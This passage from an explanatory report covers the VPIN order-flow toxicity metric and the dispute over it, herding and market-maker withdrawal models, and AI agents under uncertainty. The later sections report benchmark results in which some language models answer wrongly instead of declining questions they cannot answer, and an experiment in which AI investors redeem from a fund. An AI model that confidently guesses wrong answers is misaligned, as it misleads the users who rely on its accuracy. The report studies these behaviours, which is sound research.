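| Any of these | Only the crude agent | 31% | 69% |

If any agent can act alone, the careful agents' withdrawal slightly reduces the chance of harm, because they could never have stopped the crude agent and they sometimes make mistakes too. But many useful acts no longer happen. Under a majority vote, their withdrawal raises the chance of the harmful act from about one in a thousand to almost one in three. Withdrawal therefore does the most damage in systems that made good use of capable agents' judgement. Requiring a minimum number of votes would prevent this, but then nothing would happen until the careful agents returned.

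Rules can also allow errors to be corrected after a decision. If a reviewer reversed nine in ten harmful acts before they did damage, the crude agent acting alone would cause harm about 3 percent of the time, which is still about 30 times the rate under a full majority vote. Such review works only for acts that someone can undo, which includes most mistaken payments but not Austin's release of rabbits.

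Removing agents that do harm helps if mistakes are small and frequent. The crude agent has a 31 percent chance of going ahead with each harmful act, so it would make its first such mistake after about three opportunities on average. Expelling it then would prevent the rest, unless another crude agent took its place. Financial losses can remove an agent without anyone stepping in, as with the inattentive dealer, but only if the agent bears the losses from its own mistakes. Other people bore most of the losses from Austin's rabbits.

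## Can a toxicity metric give warning before liquidity disappears?

An early warning that capable agents are about to withdraw would let exchanges slow trading, long-term buyers prepare, and market makers adjust their prices gradually instead of leaving in a rush. The bid-ask spread is a poor signal, since it gave almost no warning of the Flash Crash.

The best-known attempt at a better gauge is VPIN, the volume-synchronized probability of informed trading. The Cornell economists David Easley and Maureen O'Hara designed it with Marcos López de Prado, then a head of high-frequency trading at the investment firm Tudor. It estimates order-flow toxicity, which is how much incoming orders expose market makers to adverse selection.

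### How VPIN works

VPIN grew out of a model much like Glosten and Milgrom's. In each trading period, news arrives with probability *α*. If it does, informed traders send orders at a rate *μ*, all on the same side. Uninformed buyers and uninformed sellers each send orders at a rate *ε*, whether or not there is news. The expected share of orders that come from informed traders is

PIN = *αμ* ÷ (*αμ* + 2*ε*).

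If news arrives in 40 percent of periods and brings 50 informed orders, while uninformed traders always send 90 buy orders and 90 sell orders, then *αμ* is 20, 2*ε* is 180, and PIN is 10 percent.

Nobody can see which orders are informed, so researchers used to infer these rates from daily counts of purchases and sales. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2012), in *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World*, take a shortcut. Uninformed purchases and sales should roughly cancel out, while informed orders pile up on one side. The gap between buying and selling can therefore stand in for *αμ*, and total volume for *αμ* + 2*ε*. The calculation has three steps:

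1. Divide trading into buckets of equal volume, *V*, usually a fiftieth of an average day's trading. Buckets fill faster when trading is heavy, so new readings come more often when there is more news.
2. Estimate how much of each bucket was buying. Every trade has a buyer and a seller, so "buying" here means that the buyer took the initiative by accepting a standing offer. Public data often omit this, so a method called bulk classification infers it from price changes.
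3. Add up the gaps between buying and selling over the last *n* buckets, usually 50, and divide by their total volume:

VPIN = (sum of |sells − buys|) ÷ (*n* × *V*).

Bulk classification cuts trading into short bars, usually of one minute. In each bar, it counts as buying the fraction

*Z*(price change ÷ *σ*),

where *σ* is the standard deviation of price changes from bar to bar and *Z* is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value. If 1,000 contracts trade in a minute and the price does not change, the method counts 500 as purchases. If the price rises by *σ*, it counts 841, and if the price falls by twice *σ*, it counts only 23.

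Here is VPIN for five buckets of 1,000 contracts each:

| Bucket | Buys | Sells | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 550 | 450 | 100 |
| 2 | 480 | 520 | 40 |
| 3 | 700 | 300 | 400 |
| 4 | 250 | 750 | 500 |
| 5 | 100 | 900 | 800 |

The gaps add up to 1,840, so VPIN is 1,840 ÷ 5,000, or 0.368. Suppose the next bucket has 50 buys and 950 sells. Bucket 1 drops out, the total becomes 2,640, and VPIN jumps to 0.528.

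Bucket 3 was mostly buying and buckets 4 and 5 were mostly selling, but all three raise VPIN. A high reading therefore indicates lopsided trading but doesn't predict which way the price will go. The level also depends on the settings, so users compare each reading with the same contract's past readings. A reading at the 99th percentile is higher than 99 percent of them.

Lopsided trading can also arise by chance. If each bucket consisted of ten orders of 100 contracts, and uninformed traders chose to buy or sell by coin flip, VPIN would still average about 0.25. Large investors add to the imbalance when they split one big order into many small ones on the same side. For these reasons, *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) compares its measure of imbalance with what random trading would produce, and treats the measure only as an upper limit on toxicity.

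### What its designers claimed

In *The Microstructure of the 'Flash Crash'* (2011), Easley and colleagues reported that order flow had become more toxic in the hours and days before the crash of 6 May 2010. VPIN passed its 90th percentile at 11:55 a.m. New York time and its 95th by 1:08 p.m. By 2:30, they wrote, it had reached its highest level in the history of the E-mini. The fund company's selling program started two minutes later.

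In their 2012 paper, they looked for a general link between VPIN and volatility, using E-mini data from 2008 to 2011 and a window of 250 buckets, about a week of trading. VPIN had a correlation of 0.40 with the size of the price change over the next bucket. When VPIN was in its lowest quarter, more than 90 percent of the next price changes were smaller than 0.25 percent. Over 84 percent of changes larger than 0.75 percent came straight after a VPIN reading in the top quarter.

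But most high readings did not come just before a large price change. Easley and colleagues argue that the danger comes from VPIN staying high, as market makers gradually reach the limit of what they will tolerate. They divided the top quarter of readings into five bands and measured how much the price moved while VPIN stayed within a band. In about 52 percent of cases, the largest price move during that time exceeded 0.75 percent. With the best settings they tried, this rose to 79 percent.

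Easley and colleagues also describe a crash that VPIN missed. In June 2011, natural gas futures fell 8.1 percent within seconds and bounced back, while VPIN was fairly low. Market watchers blamed a mistyped order or a faulty program. Easley and colleagues take this as a sign that VPIN can separate toxic crashes from accidents. That would be useful to a regulator afterwards, but anyone relying on VPIN would have had no warning of this crash.

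The 2011 paper argued that the Flash Crash might not have happened if market makers had stayed, and to help them stay, it proposed a "VPIN contract" whose value would rise and fall with VPIN. *The Exchange of Flow Toxicity* (2011), by the same three authors, said that traders could use the contract to insure themselves against unexpected toxicity, and that its price would show how much toxicity they expected.

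Suppose a market maker loses $10,000 whenever VPIN rises by 0.01, and buys contracts that gain the same amount. Rising toxicity then costs it nothing, so it has less reason to leave. But this works only if VPIN closely follows the market maker's losses. In the natural gas crash, the contracts would have paid little or nothing. Someone also has to sell the contracts and bear the losses in a crisis, but the firms that understand the risk best are mostly market makers, who would want to buy.

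The designers had a financial interest in VPIN's success. They had applied for a patent, and Tudor owned the trademark.

### Does VPIN add anything to volatility?

Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, rebuilt VPIN from the exchange's own trading records and could not confirm that it hit a record high before the crash. The original version stood at about 0.53 just before the crash, a level it had exceeded on 26 earlier days since the start of 2008, or roughly once a month. It reached its record only after the crash was over. The later version, which uses bulk classification, had been higher on 49 earlier days.

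Their larger objection is that VPIN rises when trading speeds up, even if the balance of buying and selling stays the same. The original version counted all of a minute's volume as buying if the price rose in that minute and as selling if it fell. Suppose a bucket of 40,000 contracts takes 20 quiet minutes to fill, and each minute is equally likely to count as buying or selling. The average gap between buying and selling is then about 18 percent of the bucket. If trading becomes ten times as heavy, the bucket fills in two minutes and the average gap rises to 50 percent, so VPIN nearly triples although nobody's information has changed.

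When Andersen and Bondarenko removed this effect by using bars of equal volume instead of equal time, the link between VPIN and later volatility turned negative.

Bulk classification has a different flaw, which Andersen and Bondarenko describe in *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute* (2013). It infers the gap between buying and selling from the size of the price change, so a minute in which the price moves by twice *σ* counts as 95 percent one-sided, whatever traders actually did. Large price changes therefore produce a high VPIN. Because volatile periods tend to continue, a high VPIN also tends to come before more large price changes. To be useful as a warning, VPIN must improve a forecast that already accounts for recent volume and volatility, and Andersen and Bondarenko found that it does not.

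*Assessing Measures of Order Flow Toxicity via Perfect Trade Classification* (2013) tested how well bulk classification identifies buying and selling. It matched five years of E-mini trades with standing offers, which showed whether the buyer or the seller had initiated the trade in over 99.95 percent of cases. It then compared bulk classification with the tick rule, an older method that counts a trade as a purchase if the price has risen since the last trade and as a sale if it has fallen. If the price has not changed, the trade gets the same label as the one before. The tick rule misclassified 2.3 percent of trading and bulk classification 8.3 percent, with more errors in volatile periods. High VPIN readings calculated from the accurate data tended to come before calmer trading.

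Percentiles can make an alarm seem rarer than it is. VPIN produces about 50 readings a day, so one reading in 100 could mean an alarm every two days or a cluster once a year. Andersen and Bondarenko, using bulk classification, found that VPIN passed its 99th percentile on 3.1 percent of days, about eight a year, and its 90th on about 16 percent. A rule that halts the market at the 90th percentile, an example given by Easley and colleagues, would have halted E-mini trading on about 40 days a year.

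Even the stricter alarm would give mostly false warnings if crashes are rare. Suppose a crash happens on one day in 1,000, and the alarm sounds on 90 percent of crash days and 3 percent of other days. Over 10,000 days, it would give 9 correct warnings and about 300 false ones.

The VIX, an index of the volatility that option prices imply for the coming month, also did better than VPIN on the day itself. At 2 p.m. on 6 May, the amount by which the VIX exceeded its average for the past month was close to its 99th percentile, while VPIN with bulk classification was at about its 80th.

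### The designers' reply

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2012), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash: A Comment*, replied that their critics had attacked a method they did not advocate and conclusions they had not drawn. They repeated this in *VPIN and the Flash Crash: A rejoinder* (2014) and said that independent research supported them. This complaint applies less to Andersen and Bondarenko's later work, which tests bulk classification directly.

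The rejoinder also defended the warning, arguing that VPIN had stayed above its 99th percentile for more than an hour before the crash. Andersen and Bondarenko put VPIN lower an hour before the crash, at the 95th percentile for the original version and the 79th for the later one.

VPIN's designers argue more convincingly that an informed trader may post an offer and wait instead of accepting someone else's, so knowing who initiated a trade does not reveal who knew more. This does limit what Andersen and Bondarenko's "perfect" data can show, but it also weakens VPIN, which assumes that a gap between buyer-initiated and seller-initiated trading points to informed traders. If the true gap is a poor guide to toxicity, there is little reason to trust an inaccurate estimate of it that follows price changes.

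The strongest support for VPIN came from computer scientists at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In *A big data approach to analyzing market volatility* (2013), Wu, Bethel and colleagues tested 16,000 combinations of settings on five and a half years of futures data. Good settings raised VPIN's accuracy from 80 to 93 percent, with a false-alarm rate of 7 percent.

That rate depends on a generous definition of a correct alarm. The laboratory's *Sensitivity Analysis of the VPIN Metric* counts an alarm as correct if the price then moves more than it does in a randomly chosen period of the same length, even if there is no crash or loss of liquidity. Song, Wu and Simon point out that the rate also depends heavily on the settings. Settings chosen because they worked well on past data usually do less well on new data.

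Andersen and Bondarenko answered with a simpler alarm, which went off whenever the daily volatility of S&P 500 futures was in its top 5 percent. The volatility that followed was always above average. Wu, Bethel and colleagues (2014), in *Testing VPIN on Big Data*, objected that this perfect score came from dividing zero false alarms by zero alarms. That is hard to accept, because 5 percent of days set off the alarm by definition. Two of their other points are stronger. They averaged their false-alarm rate over 94 very different contracts, which is a harder test than one share index. They also found fewer than 20 alarms per contract over the whole period at the 99th percentile, because high readings come in clusters.

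### An independent test on trading halts

Volatility is only an indirect sign of toxicity, so *Evaluating VPIN as a trigger for single-stock circuit breakers* (Abad, Massot and Pascual, 2017) examines liquidity itself, using 12 years of data on 45 Spanish shares. The Spanish exchange briefly halts trading in a share when its price is about to move beyond a set limit, which happened 6,740 times in the sample.

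An alarm began when VPIN passed its 99th percentile and ended when it fell below its 85th. Only 7 to 10 percent of halts happened during an alarm, depending on the type of bar. That is still better than chance, because alarms covered perhaps 1 percent of trading hours.

Most alarms were not followed by an unusual loss of liquidity either. Abad and colleagues called a spread extreme if it was wider than 99 percent of spreads on comparable days, so about 1 percent would be extreme by chance. In the five minutes after an alarm began, 12 to 14 percent of spreads were extreme. The quantity on offer was extremely low after only 3 to 5 percent of alarms.

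Volatility showed a stronger pattern, but VPIN alarms often came too late to be useful because the market was already turbulent. With one-minute bars, volatility was extreme just before 50 percent of alarms and just after 39 percent of them. Trading volume also surged in the last five minutes before an alarm.

VPIN's alarms also depended heavily on the choice of bar. Only 29 percent of the alarms with time bars also appeared with volume bars. Two exchanges using VPIN with different bars could therefore get alarms on largely different days.

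Spreads were wider around halts that happened during an alarm than around other halts. Most such differences disappeared after Abad and colleagues controlled for earlier volatility, but some remained, mainly with volume bars. VPIN may contain a little information that earlier volatility does not.

Both sides agree that VPIN was high before the Flash Crash and that high readings tend to come before volatile trading. The claim that VPIN reached a record high before the crash has not held up, and there is little evidence that it detects toxicity rather than recent volume and volatility. Researchers still cite VPIN. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* presents the argument as unresolved, and *ForesightFlow* (2026), which looks for informed trading in prediction markets, notes that VPIN is widely used but has been criticized.

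### A simulated Bitcoin crash

Cryptocurrency markets offer many more crashes to study. In *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation*, Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2026) found 66 crash-like events in one Bitcoin futures contract between June 2020 and December 2024. They used these events to build a simulated market with 100 agents: trend followers, random traders, market makers, and contrarians who buy after large falls. They used a language model to suggest how each type should behave, based on data from the real events. They did not test whether VPIN gave warning of these events.

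Each market maker cancels its offers when volatility passes a threshold set for that market maker, so withdrawal under stress is an assumption of the simulation rather than a finding. The price crashed in 88 of 500 runs, where a crash meant a fall of at least 1.93 percent within a second.

Order-flow pressure, the balance of buying over selling, gave a good warning. Pham and colleagues averaged it over the 20 seconds ending two seconds before the crash, which leaves enough time for a program to react but not a person. Given a random crash run and a random calm run, this measure distinguishes them correctly about 94 percent of the time.

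Yet pressure did not seem to drive the crashes. Pham and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the runs and used it to estimate the effect of reducing each warning sign by one standard deviation. Reducing pressure barely changed the predicted crash rate, from 17.6 to 17.4 percent, while reducing "leverage" lowered it to 13.6 percent. Their measure of leverage combines how fast the price is moving with how fast that movement is changing, and doesn't record borrowing, so the best predictor of a crash was once again recent price movement. They did not rerun the simulation with less pressure or leverage, and they limit their conclusions to the simulated market.

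### Equal volatility, unequal stress

If VPIN mostly repeats what volatility already shows, a regulator might simply watch volatility. Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, proves that this can miss something important. In this model, the price change in each period is

*β* × (direction of the last change) + news,

where the direction is +1 after a rise and −1 after a fall. If most traders follow the herd, buying after rises and selling after falls, *β* is positive. If arbitrageurs who trade against the last move dominate, *β* is negative.

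A herding market where *β* is 1 and an arbitrage market where it is −1 have the same volatility, number of large losses and trading volume if the standard deviation of the news is 1. Rises and falls are equally common, so in both markets traders push the price up by 1 half the time and down by 1 the other half. Price changes of every size are therefore equally frequent in the two markets.

The two markets differ only in the order of their price changes. After a fall in the herding market, traders push the price down by 1, so it falls again unless there is good news of more than 1. Another fall follows 84 percent of the time, so a run of falls lasts 1 ÷ 0.16, or about 6.3 periods on average. In the arbitrage market, another fall follows only 16 percent of the time, and the average run lasts 1.2 periods. Each market has about 500 falls in 1,000 periods, but they are grouped into about 80 runs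 in the herding market and 420 in the arbitrage market.

These figures count every fall as stress, however small. In one check, Aldridge counts only falls larger than 1 and sets *β* to 0.8 or −0.8. Stress then lasts 1.7 periods on average with herding and 1.04 with arbitrage, a much smaller difference.

A simple count can tell the two markets apart. If the price moves in the same direction as last time in more than half of all periods, herding dominates. Aldridge shows that

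9 × (*s* ÷ *β*)² × ln(1 ÷ *δ*)

observations are enough to keep the chance of error below *δ*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the news and *β* is no larger than *s*. For a 5 percent chance of error, that is 27 observations if herding is as strong as the news, but about 2,700 if it is a tenth as strong. No other test can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

Aldridge does not discuss VPIN, but it would also fail to distinguish the two markets if each bucket covered one period, because the gap between buying and selling is the same size in both. Longer buckets would do better, because a run of selling would add up within a bucket while alternating purchases and sales would cancel out. Andersen and Bondarenko tried a related version of VPIN in which buying in one bucket could offset selling in another. It was less noisy and seemed to help detect one-way selling around the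 Flash Crash, but they did not recommend relying on it.

Real markets may be harder to interpret. In Aldridge's paper, hourly data on three cryptocurrencies from March 2024 to February 2026 showed no clear herding or arbitrage overall, but hours with losses above 2 percent clustered slightly more than chance would explain. Aldridge attributes this to the alternation of calm and volatile periods, which the model does not include.

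### Leaving together and returning late

Aldridge then adds traders who can choose whether to join the herd. Those who seek profit and pay to trade never bet against the herd. They either stay out or become "riders", who buy ahead of the herd's predictable buying and sell ahead of its selling. Each rider makes price moves more likely to continue, which makes riding more profitable for the others. The most calculating traders in the model can therefore stay in the market and prolong the stress.

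Market makers earn a spread for taking the other side of the herd's trades, but they lose money when a price move continues. In Aldridge's numerical example, they break even if moves continue two-thirds of the time. Riders make moves more likely to continue, and market makers reduce that likelihood by absorbing some of the herd's orders. When riders' capital rises to 0.51 in the model's units, all the market makers leave at once, and they return only when it falls below 0.21.

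The gap between those thresholds exists because each market maker's presence makes trading safer for the others. When riders' capital is 0.40 and all the market makers are present, moves continue 64 percent of the time, and each market maker earns about 0.007 per unit traded. If the others have left, moves continue 69 percent of the time, and a market maker who returned alone would lose about 0.008. So whether market makers trade at this level of capital depends on whether they were already in the market.

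The market makers leave suddenly, but the damage in this example is modest, with the average run of falls lengthening from 3.0 to 3.4 periods. Because the market makers are identical, the result supports the rival possibility that similar agents all leave together, and doesn't show that more capable agents leave first.

Raising the market makers' spread only slightly, from 0.20 to 0.21, would move the exit point from 0.51 to about 0.77. A higher fee on every trade could drive out the riders, but no such fee would persuade them to bet against the herd.

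### A warning that empties the market

Easley and colleagues hoped that VPIN would help market makers control their risk and stay in the market. A firm that learns early that informed trading has increased can widen its spread a little, instead of finding out through heavy losses and leaving. But a warning can also prompt a firm to leave, and an article on VPIN in the business magazine strategy+business notes that one market maker's exit can set off an avalanche of others.

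Aldridge's example shows how even a false alarm could drive market makers out. When riders' capital is 0.40, market makers are earning money and have no reason to leave. Suppose a public alarm then sounds by mistake. A firm that knows it is a mistake may still expect the others to leave, and if they do, staying will cost it money. So it leaves too, and the market stays empty until riders' capital falls below 0.21.

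The alarm can have this effect without containing any new information. Anyone can calculate VPIN from trading data, and Andersen and Bondarenko point out that high-frequency firms already study order flow closely. A public alarm mainly gives every firm the same moment to act and a reason to expect the others to act too.

Automatic halts create a similar problem. If traders know that trading will stop when VPIN reaches a certain level, those who want to sell have a reason to do so before it gets there, and their selling pushes VPIN higher. VPIN may also stay high after trading resumes, because it averages over many past buckets. In the Spanish data, a typical alarm lasted 55 to 78 buckets, more than a normal day's trading. A simple rule could therefore halt a market again after it had recovered.

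Keeping the alarm private would avoid a public rush, but firms without it would be like the inattentive dealer, still quoting the old prices after the best-equipped firms had left. A public alarm would also reach the less attentive firms, which reduces the risk that they are left to set prices alone but makes it more likely that nobody will quote at all.

Warnings also become harder to evaluate once people act on them. An alarm will look accurate if it causes traders to withdraw, and false if it leads an exchange to prevent a crash. The tests on past data avoid this problem because few traders, if any, were responding to VPIN at the time. But that also means they can't show how a market would behave if everyone were watching it.

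## Do more capable AI systems hold back when they are unsure?

Researchers can rarely tell from market data how well a trader judges its own uncertainty. AI models are easier to test, because they can ask a model thousands of questions and count how often it declines to answer instead of guessing. They call this abstention.

Whether a model declines to answer when unsure depends partly on its calibration, which is how well its confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model is 80 percent confident in each of 100 answers, about 80 of them will be right. But a model also needs a confidence threshold below which it declines to answer. Even a perfectly calibrated model may guess at everything if its training rewarded right answers and never penalized wrong ones.

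Early evidence suggested that as models advanced, they became less willing to abstain from answering, though newer results are more varied. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) found that larger models trained to follow instructions avoided fewer questions than earlier models did, and often gave wrong answers instead. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that training models to reason step by step made them worse at declining questions they could not answer.

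### Scoring a guess against a refusal

Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing firm, uses *AA-Omniscience v1.1* to test models on factual questions about subjects such as law, health and software engineering. A model's score is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, and a refusal counts as zero. Guessing therefore raises a model's score on average only when its chance of being right is above 50 percent. If the chance is 30 percent, a guess loses 0.4 points on average, whereas it would gain 0.3 points on a test that counts only right answers.

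Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* reports that when the test was new, the best score was 4.8 and only three models scored above zero. By late October 2026, the best score was 54.

The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easier to understand as a guessing rate. It is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of all those it failed to answer correctly. The rest are questions it declined or answered in part. The rates below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The overall score combines nine tests, including coding, science and office work.

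| Model | Developer | Overall score | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 62 | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 60 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 59 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 57 | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 50 | 4% |

How often a model abstains doesn't closely follow its overall rank. Carbon and Opus are one point apart overall, but Opus guesses more than four times as often. Among these six models, the developer predicts guessing better than rank does, since Google's two rarely guess and the others guess at least half the time. Carbon is more capable than Argon and guesses more. Astra is also more capable than Sol and guesses slightly more.

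The overall score also depends partly on guessing. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives avoiding wrong guesses 5 percent of the weight, which raises Carbon's score by about 2 points relative to Opus's. Carbon led Opus by only one point in October, so it would probably have been slightly behind without that part of the score.

### When guessing is good judgement

A high guessing rate doesn't always mean that a model judges its uncertainty badly. Suppose models A and B are perfectly calibrated, get 100 questions each, and answer only when they are more than 50 percent confident. Model A is 90 percent confident on 60 questions and 10 percent confident on the other 40. It answers the 60 and gets 6 wrong. With the 40 it skips, that makes 46 questions without a right answer, so its guessing rate is 6 ÷ 46, or 13 percent.

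Model B is the same as A except that it is 60 percent confident on 30 of the questions that A declined. It answers those 30, getting 18 right and 12 wrong. In total, B answers wrongly on 18 of the 28 questions it doesn't get right, a guessing rate of 64 percent. B has more knowledge than A, is just as well calibrated and scores higher (54 against 48), yet its guessing rate is almost five times as high.

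Whether a model's extra guesses were worthwhile therefore depends on how many of them were right. The published scores, accuracies and guessing rates imply roughly these results per 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 |

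Carbon gave about 13 more answers than Argon, and 10 more correct ones. The extra answers raised its score, so its higher guessing rate doesn't indicate worse judgement. Opus gave about 20 more answers than Carbon but only about 7 more correct ones, so under this test's scoring it should have declined many of those questions. The comparison is rough because the models may know different things. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model on the test at the time, and it guessed on about 69 percent of the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

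In this group, the models that know the most hold back the least, contrary to the claim that more capable agents withdraw. But a model that knows little may either guess or hold back. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest guessing rate on the earlier version of the test, at 1 percent. A low guessing rate doesn't by itself make a model useful, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

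The rate of guessing also depends on the questions. Argon guessed on 15 percent of the questions it failed to answer correctly in the earlier version of the test, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and on 4 percent in the current one, while GPT-6 Astra's rate barely changed. Between the two versions, Artificial Analysis removed some questions, added others and corrected ambiguous or faulty ones, so some of Argon's earlier errors may have come from bad questions.

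Users can also change a model's ability without retraining it by setting how much effort it puts into an answer. Opus 5.5's overall score rises from 35 at low effort to 58 at maximum, at ten times the cost. Effort matters much less on the knowledge test, where GPT-6 Astra scored 44 at high effort and 43 at the two settings above it, so thinking longer did not improve its balance of right and wrong answers. All the guessing rates in the first table are for high or maximum effort and may differ at the cheaper settings that many users choose.

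A group that counts only the answers it receives would give more influence to the models that guess. Suppose Opus, Carbon and Argon face a question that none of them can answer correctly, and each guesses independently of the others. At least one of them gives a wrong answer 57 percent of the time, and in about three-quarters of those cases only Opus does. Opus is much more capable than Argon and about as capable as Carbon, so it would be the crude agent only in the sense that it is worse at judging its own uncertainty.

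### Leaving a fund before others do

Unlike declining a test question, which has no downside for the model and affects nobody else, leaving a market can be expensive and can harm those who stay. In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues tested AI investors on this kind of decision.

A fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 can either redeem, which means taking their money out now, or stay. An investor who redeems gets 1 for certain. But the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 to raise that 1, so each redemption leaves less for the others. If *W* other investors redeem, an investor who stays gets

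2*θ* × (50 − 1.25*W*) ÷ (50 − *W*),

where *θ* is the strength of the fund's investments on a scale from 0 to 1.

When the strength is 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody else redeems, 1 if 20 others do, and about 0.79 if all 29 others do. An investor should therefore do what it expects most others to do. Redeeming is best below a strength of 0.5, and staying is best above about 0.77, whatever the others do. In between, everyone redeeming and everyone staying are both stable outcomes, but the investors are better off if everyone stays.

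Anand and colleagues filled the 30 places with one of two kinds of AI. Q-learning investors are simple programs that learn by trial and error. Each keeps a running value for redeeming and another for staying at each level of strength. It usually picks the action with the higher value but sometimes experiments, less and less often as training goes on. After each of 500,000 games, it updates the value of the action it took:

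new value = 0.9 × old value + 0.1 × payoff.

The other kind of investor was a language model, DeepSeek's R1. It received the rules in writing and decided without practice. Each investor was a separate run of the same model with the same instructions.

Anand and colleagues also ran a version with default risk. The fund's investments succeed with probability *θ* and return 2. If they fail, investors who stay get nothing. The average payoff is the same as before, so an investor that cares only about averages should not change its behaviour.

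| | Theory | Q-learning investors | Language-model investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No default risk | All leave below 0.5 and all stay above 0.77; either is possible in between | All leave below about 0.56 and all stay above it | Follow the theory at both ends but split in between |
| Default risk | No change | All leave until about 0.85 | Almost no change |

Default risk made the simple Q-learning investors leave far too readily. At a strength of 0.8, staying pays 1.6 on average if everyone stays, and still slightly more than 1 if all 29 others leave. The Q-learning investors redeemed from this sound fund anyway and got 1, while the language models, which could reason about the odds, stayed. This is the opposite of the claim that capable agents withdraw under stress and cruder ones remain.

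### Why the simple learners left

Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. For example, a learner might have correctly learned that staying is worth 1.6 at a strength of 0.8. Each default cuts that value by a tenth, so five in a row reduce it to about 0.94. The learner then leaves, because redeeming is worth 1.

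If the 25 levels of strength in the experiment come up equally often, the learner plays about 20,000 games at each. Five defaults in a row should then happen several times at each level, even though each default has only a 20 percent chance. After the learner leaves, it sees how well staying usually turns out only when it experiments, which it does less and less. Every learner that leaves also reduces the payoff for those that stay.

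Further tests support this explanation. When Anand and colleagues raised the payoff after a default from 0 to 0.75 but kept the average the same, the learners began to stay at a point about 0.2 lower. Learners that gave new results more weight were quicker to drift back to leaving, while the slowest learners stayed throughout the experiment.

So stress that a more capable agent knows how to weigh can drive out a crude one. This supports the rival possibility that crude agents leave first, but only for crude agents that learn from their own losses. Stub quotes and forgotten orders remain in place because they do not learn.

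Another result of the experiment fits the original claim better. Without default risk, the Q-learning investors all stayed once the strength was above 0.56, while some language models, which were more sophisticated than the Q-learning investors, still withdrew from the fund at strengths between 0.56 and 0.77.

The comparison doesn't isolate capability, because the two kinds of AI had different information. The language models read the payoff formula and the exact chance of default, while the learners saw only their own payoffs. A language model that had to infer the odds from a series of losses might also leave too soon. An earlier draft, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2025), comes closer to isolating capability by comparing language models with and without explicit reasoning. The models with explicit reasoning generally made fewer wasteful redemptions, but also showed larger swings from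 one round to the next.

When each investor received only a rough private estimate of the fund's strength, the language models unexpectedly became more consistent. They all assumed that the others would redeem if their estimates fell below some threshold, which brought their behaviour close to the theory's prediction. The Q-learning investors redeemed more than predicted when the estimates were less precise. Uncertainty therefore doesn't make all AI agents more likely to redeem, even when they face the same decision.

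No experiment in the paper put the two kinds of investor in the same fund, so it can't show who would decide the outcome in a mixed population. Kazinnik named such mixtures as a direction for future work in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to financial stability?* (2025). The payoff formula gives a rough idea of what might happen. Suppose half of the 30 investors are Q-learners and half are language models, the strength is 0.8, there is default risk, and both kinds behave as they did separately. The 15 Q-learners, the cruder agents, leave with 1 each. The more capable language models stay and get about 1.43 on average, instead of the 1.6 they would have had if everyone had stayed.

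### When people switch the model off

An AI system can also leave a market because its operator stops it. A trading model learns from past data, so its past profits are a poor guide once conditions move outside the range it was trained on. The operator may then switch it off even if the model would keep trading with high confidence.

Switching a model off can be sensible even when it would probably do well. Suppose it normally makes $10,000 a day, but in unfamiliar conditions its operator sees a 5 percent chance each day that it will lose $1 million. Leaving it on would lose about $40,000 a day on average, even though it would make money on 19 days out of 20.

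During the Flash Crash, many firms' trading systems paused automatically, and people then decided whether to resume trading. The firms' supervision of their systems caused these withdrawals, and more capable models might have made no difference. Withdrawals of this kind are hard to study from outside because trading records would look the same whether a model stopped itself or its operator stopped it.

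Operators could still produce the pattern the claim describes. A firm with an advanced model is likely to monitor it closely and may find its behaviour in new conditions hard to predict. Someone running a simple trading program at home may not be watching it at all. The advanced model would then be switched off first because it was better supervised. But if many firms trained their models on the same historical data, the same unfamiliar day would worry all of them, and they might switch off their models at the same time.

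Human control can also keep an AI system in a market. Kazinnik said she would be comfortable with an AI managing her investments if a person could step in when it treated a minor dip as the end of the world. A supervisor who understood the hot stove effect could overrule a learner about to leave a sound fund. *Ex Machina* recommends that regulators collect data on the types of AI that firms use and how they train it. To predict withdrawals, regulators would also need to know when operators plan to switch the systems off.

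### Capability, training or instructions

The clearest sign that training affects guessing is that models with similar knowledge can guess at very different rates. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that, at maximum effort, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol guessed on 92 percent of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, while GPT-6 Astra guessed on 51 percent. Astra was only modestly more accurate. The low guessing rates of Google's two Gemini 4 models also suggest that training matters. Outsiders can't see exactly what the developers changed, but a general rise in ability probably doesn't explain the lower rates, because equally able models from other companies guess far more.

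The wording of the instructions also affects the results. When Anand and colleagues removed all mention of money and funds from the language models' instructions and called the choices "Action A" and "Action B", the models chose the equivalent of redeeming less often, even though the payoffs were identical. Anand and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback makes models more averse to risk, and that mentioning investments triggers this aversion, but they didn't test that explanation directly. In the resource-sharing experiment by Mori and Johnson, telling agents to be cautious or optimistic changed the results more than switching between larger and smaller models did.

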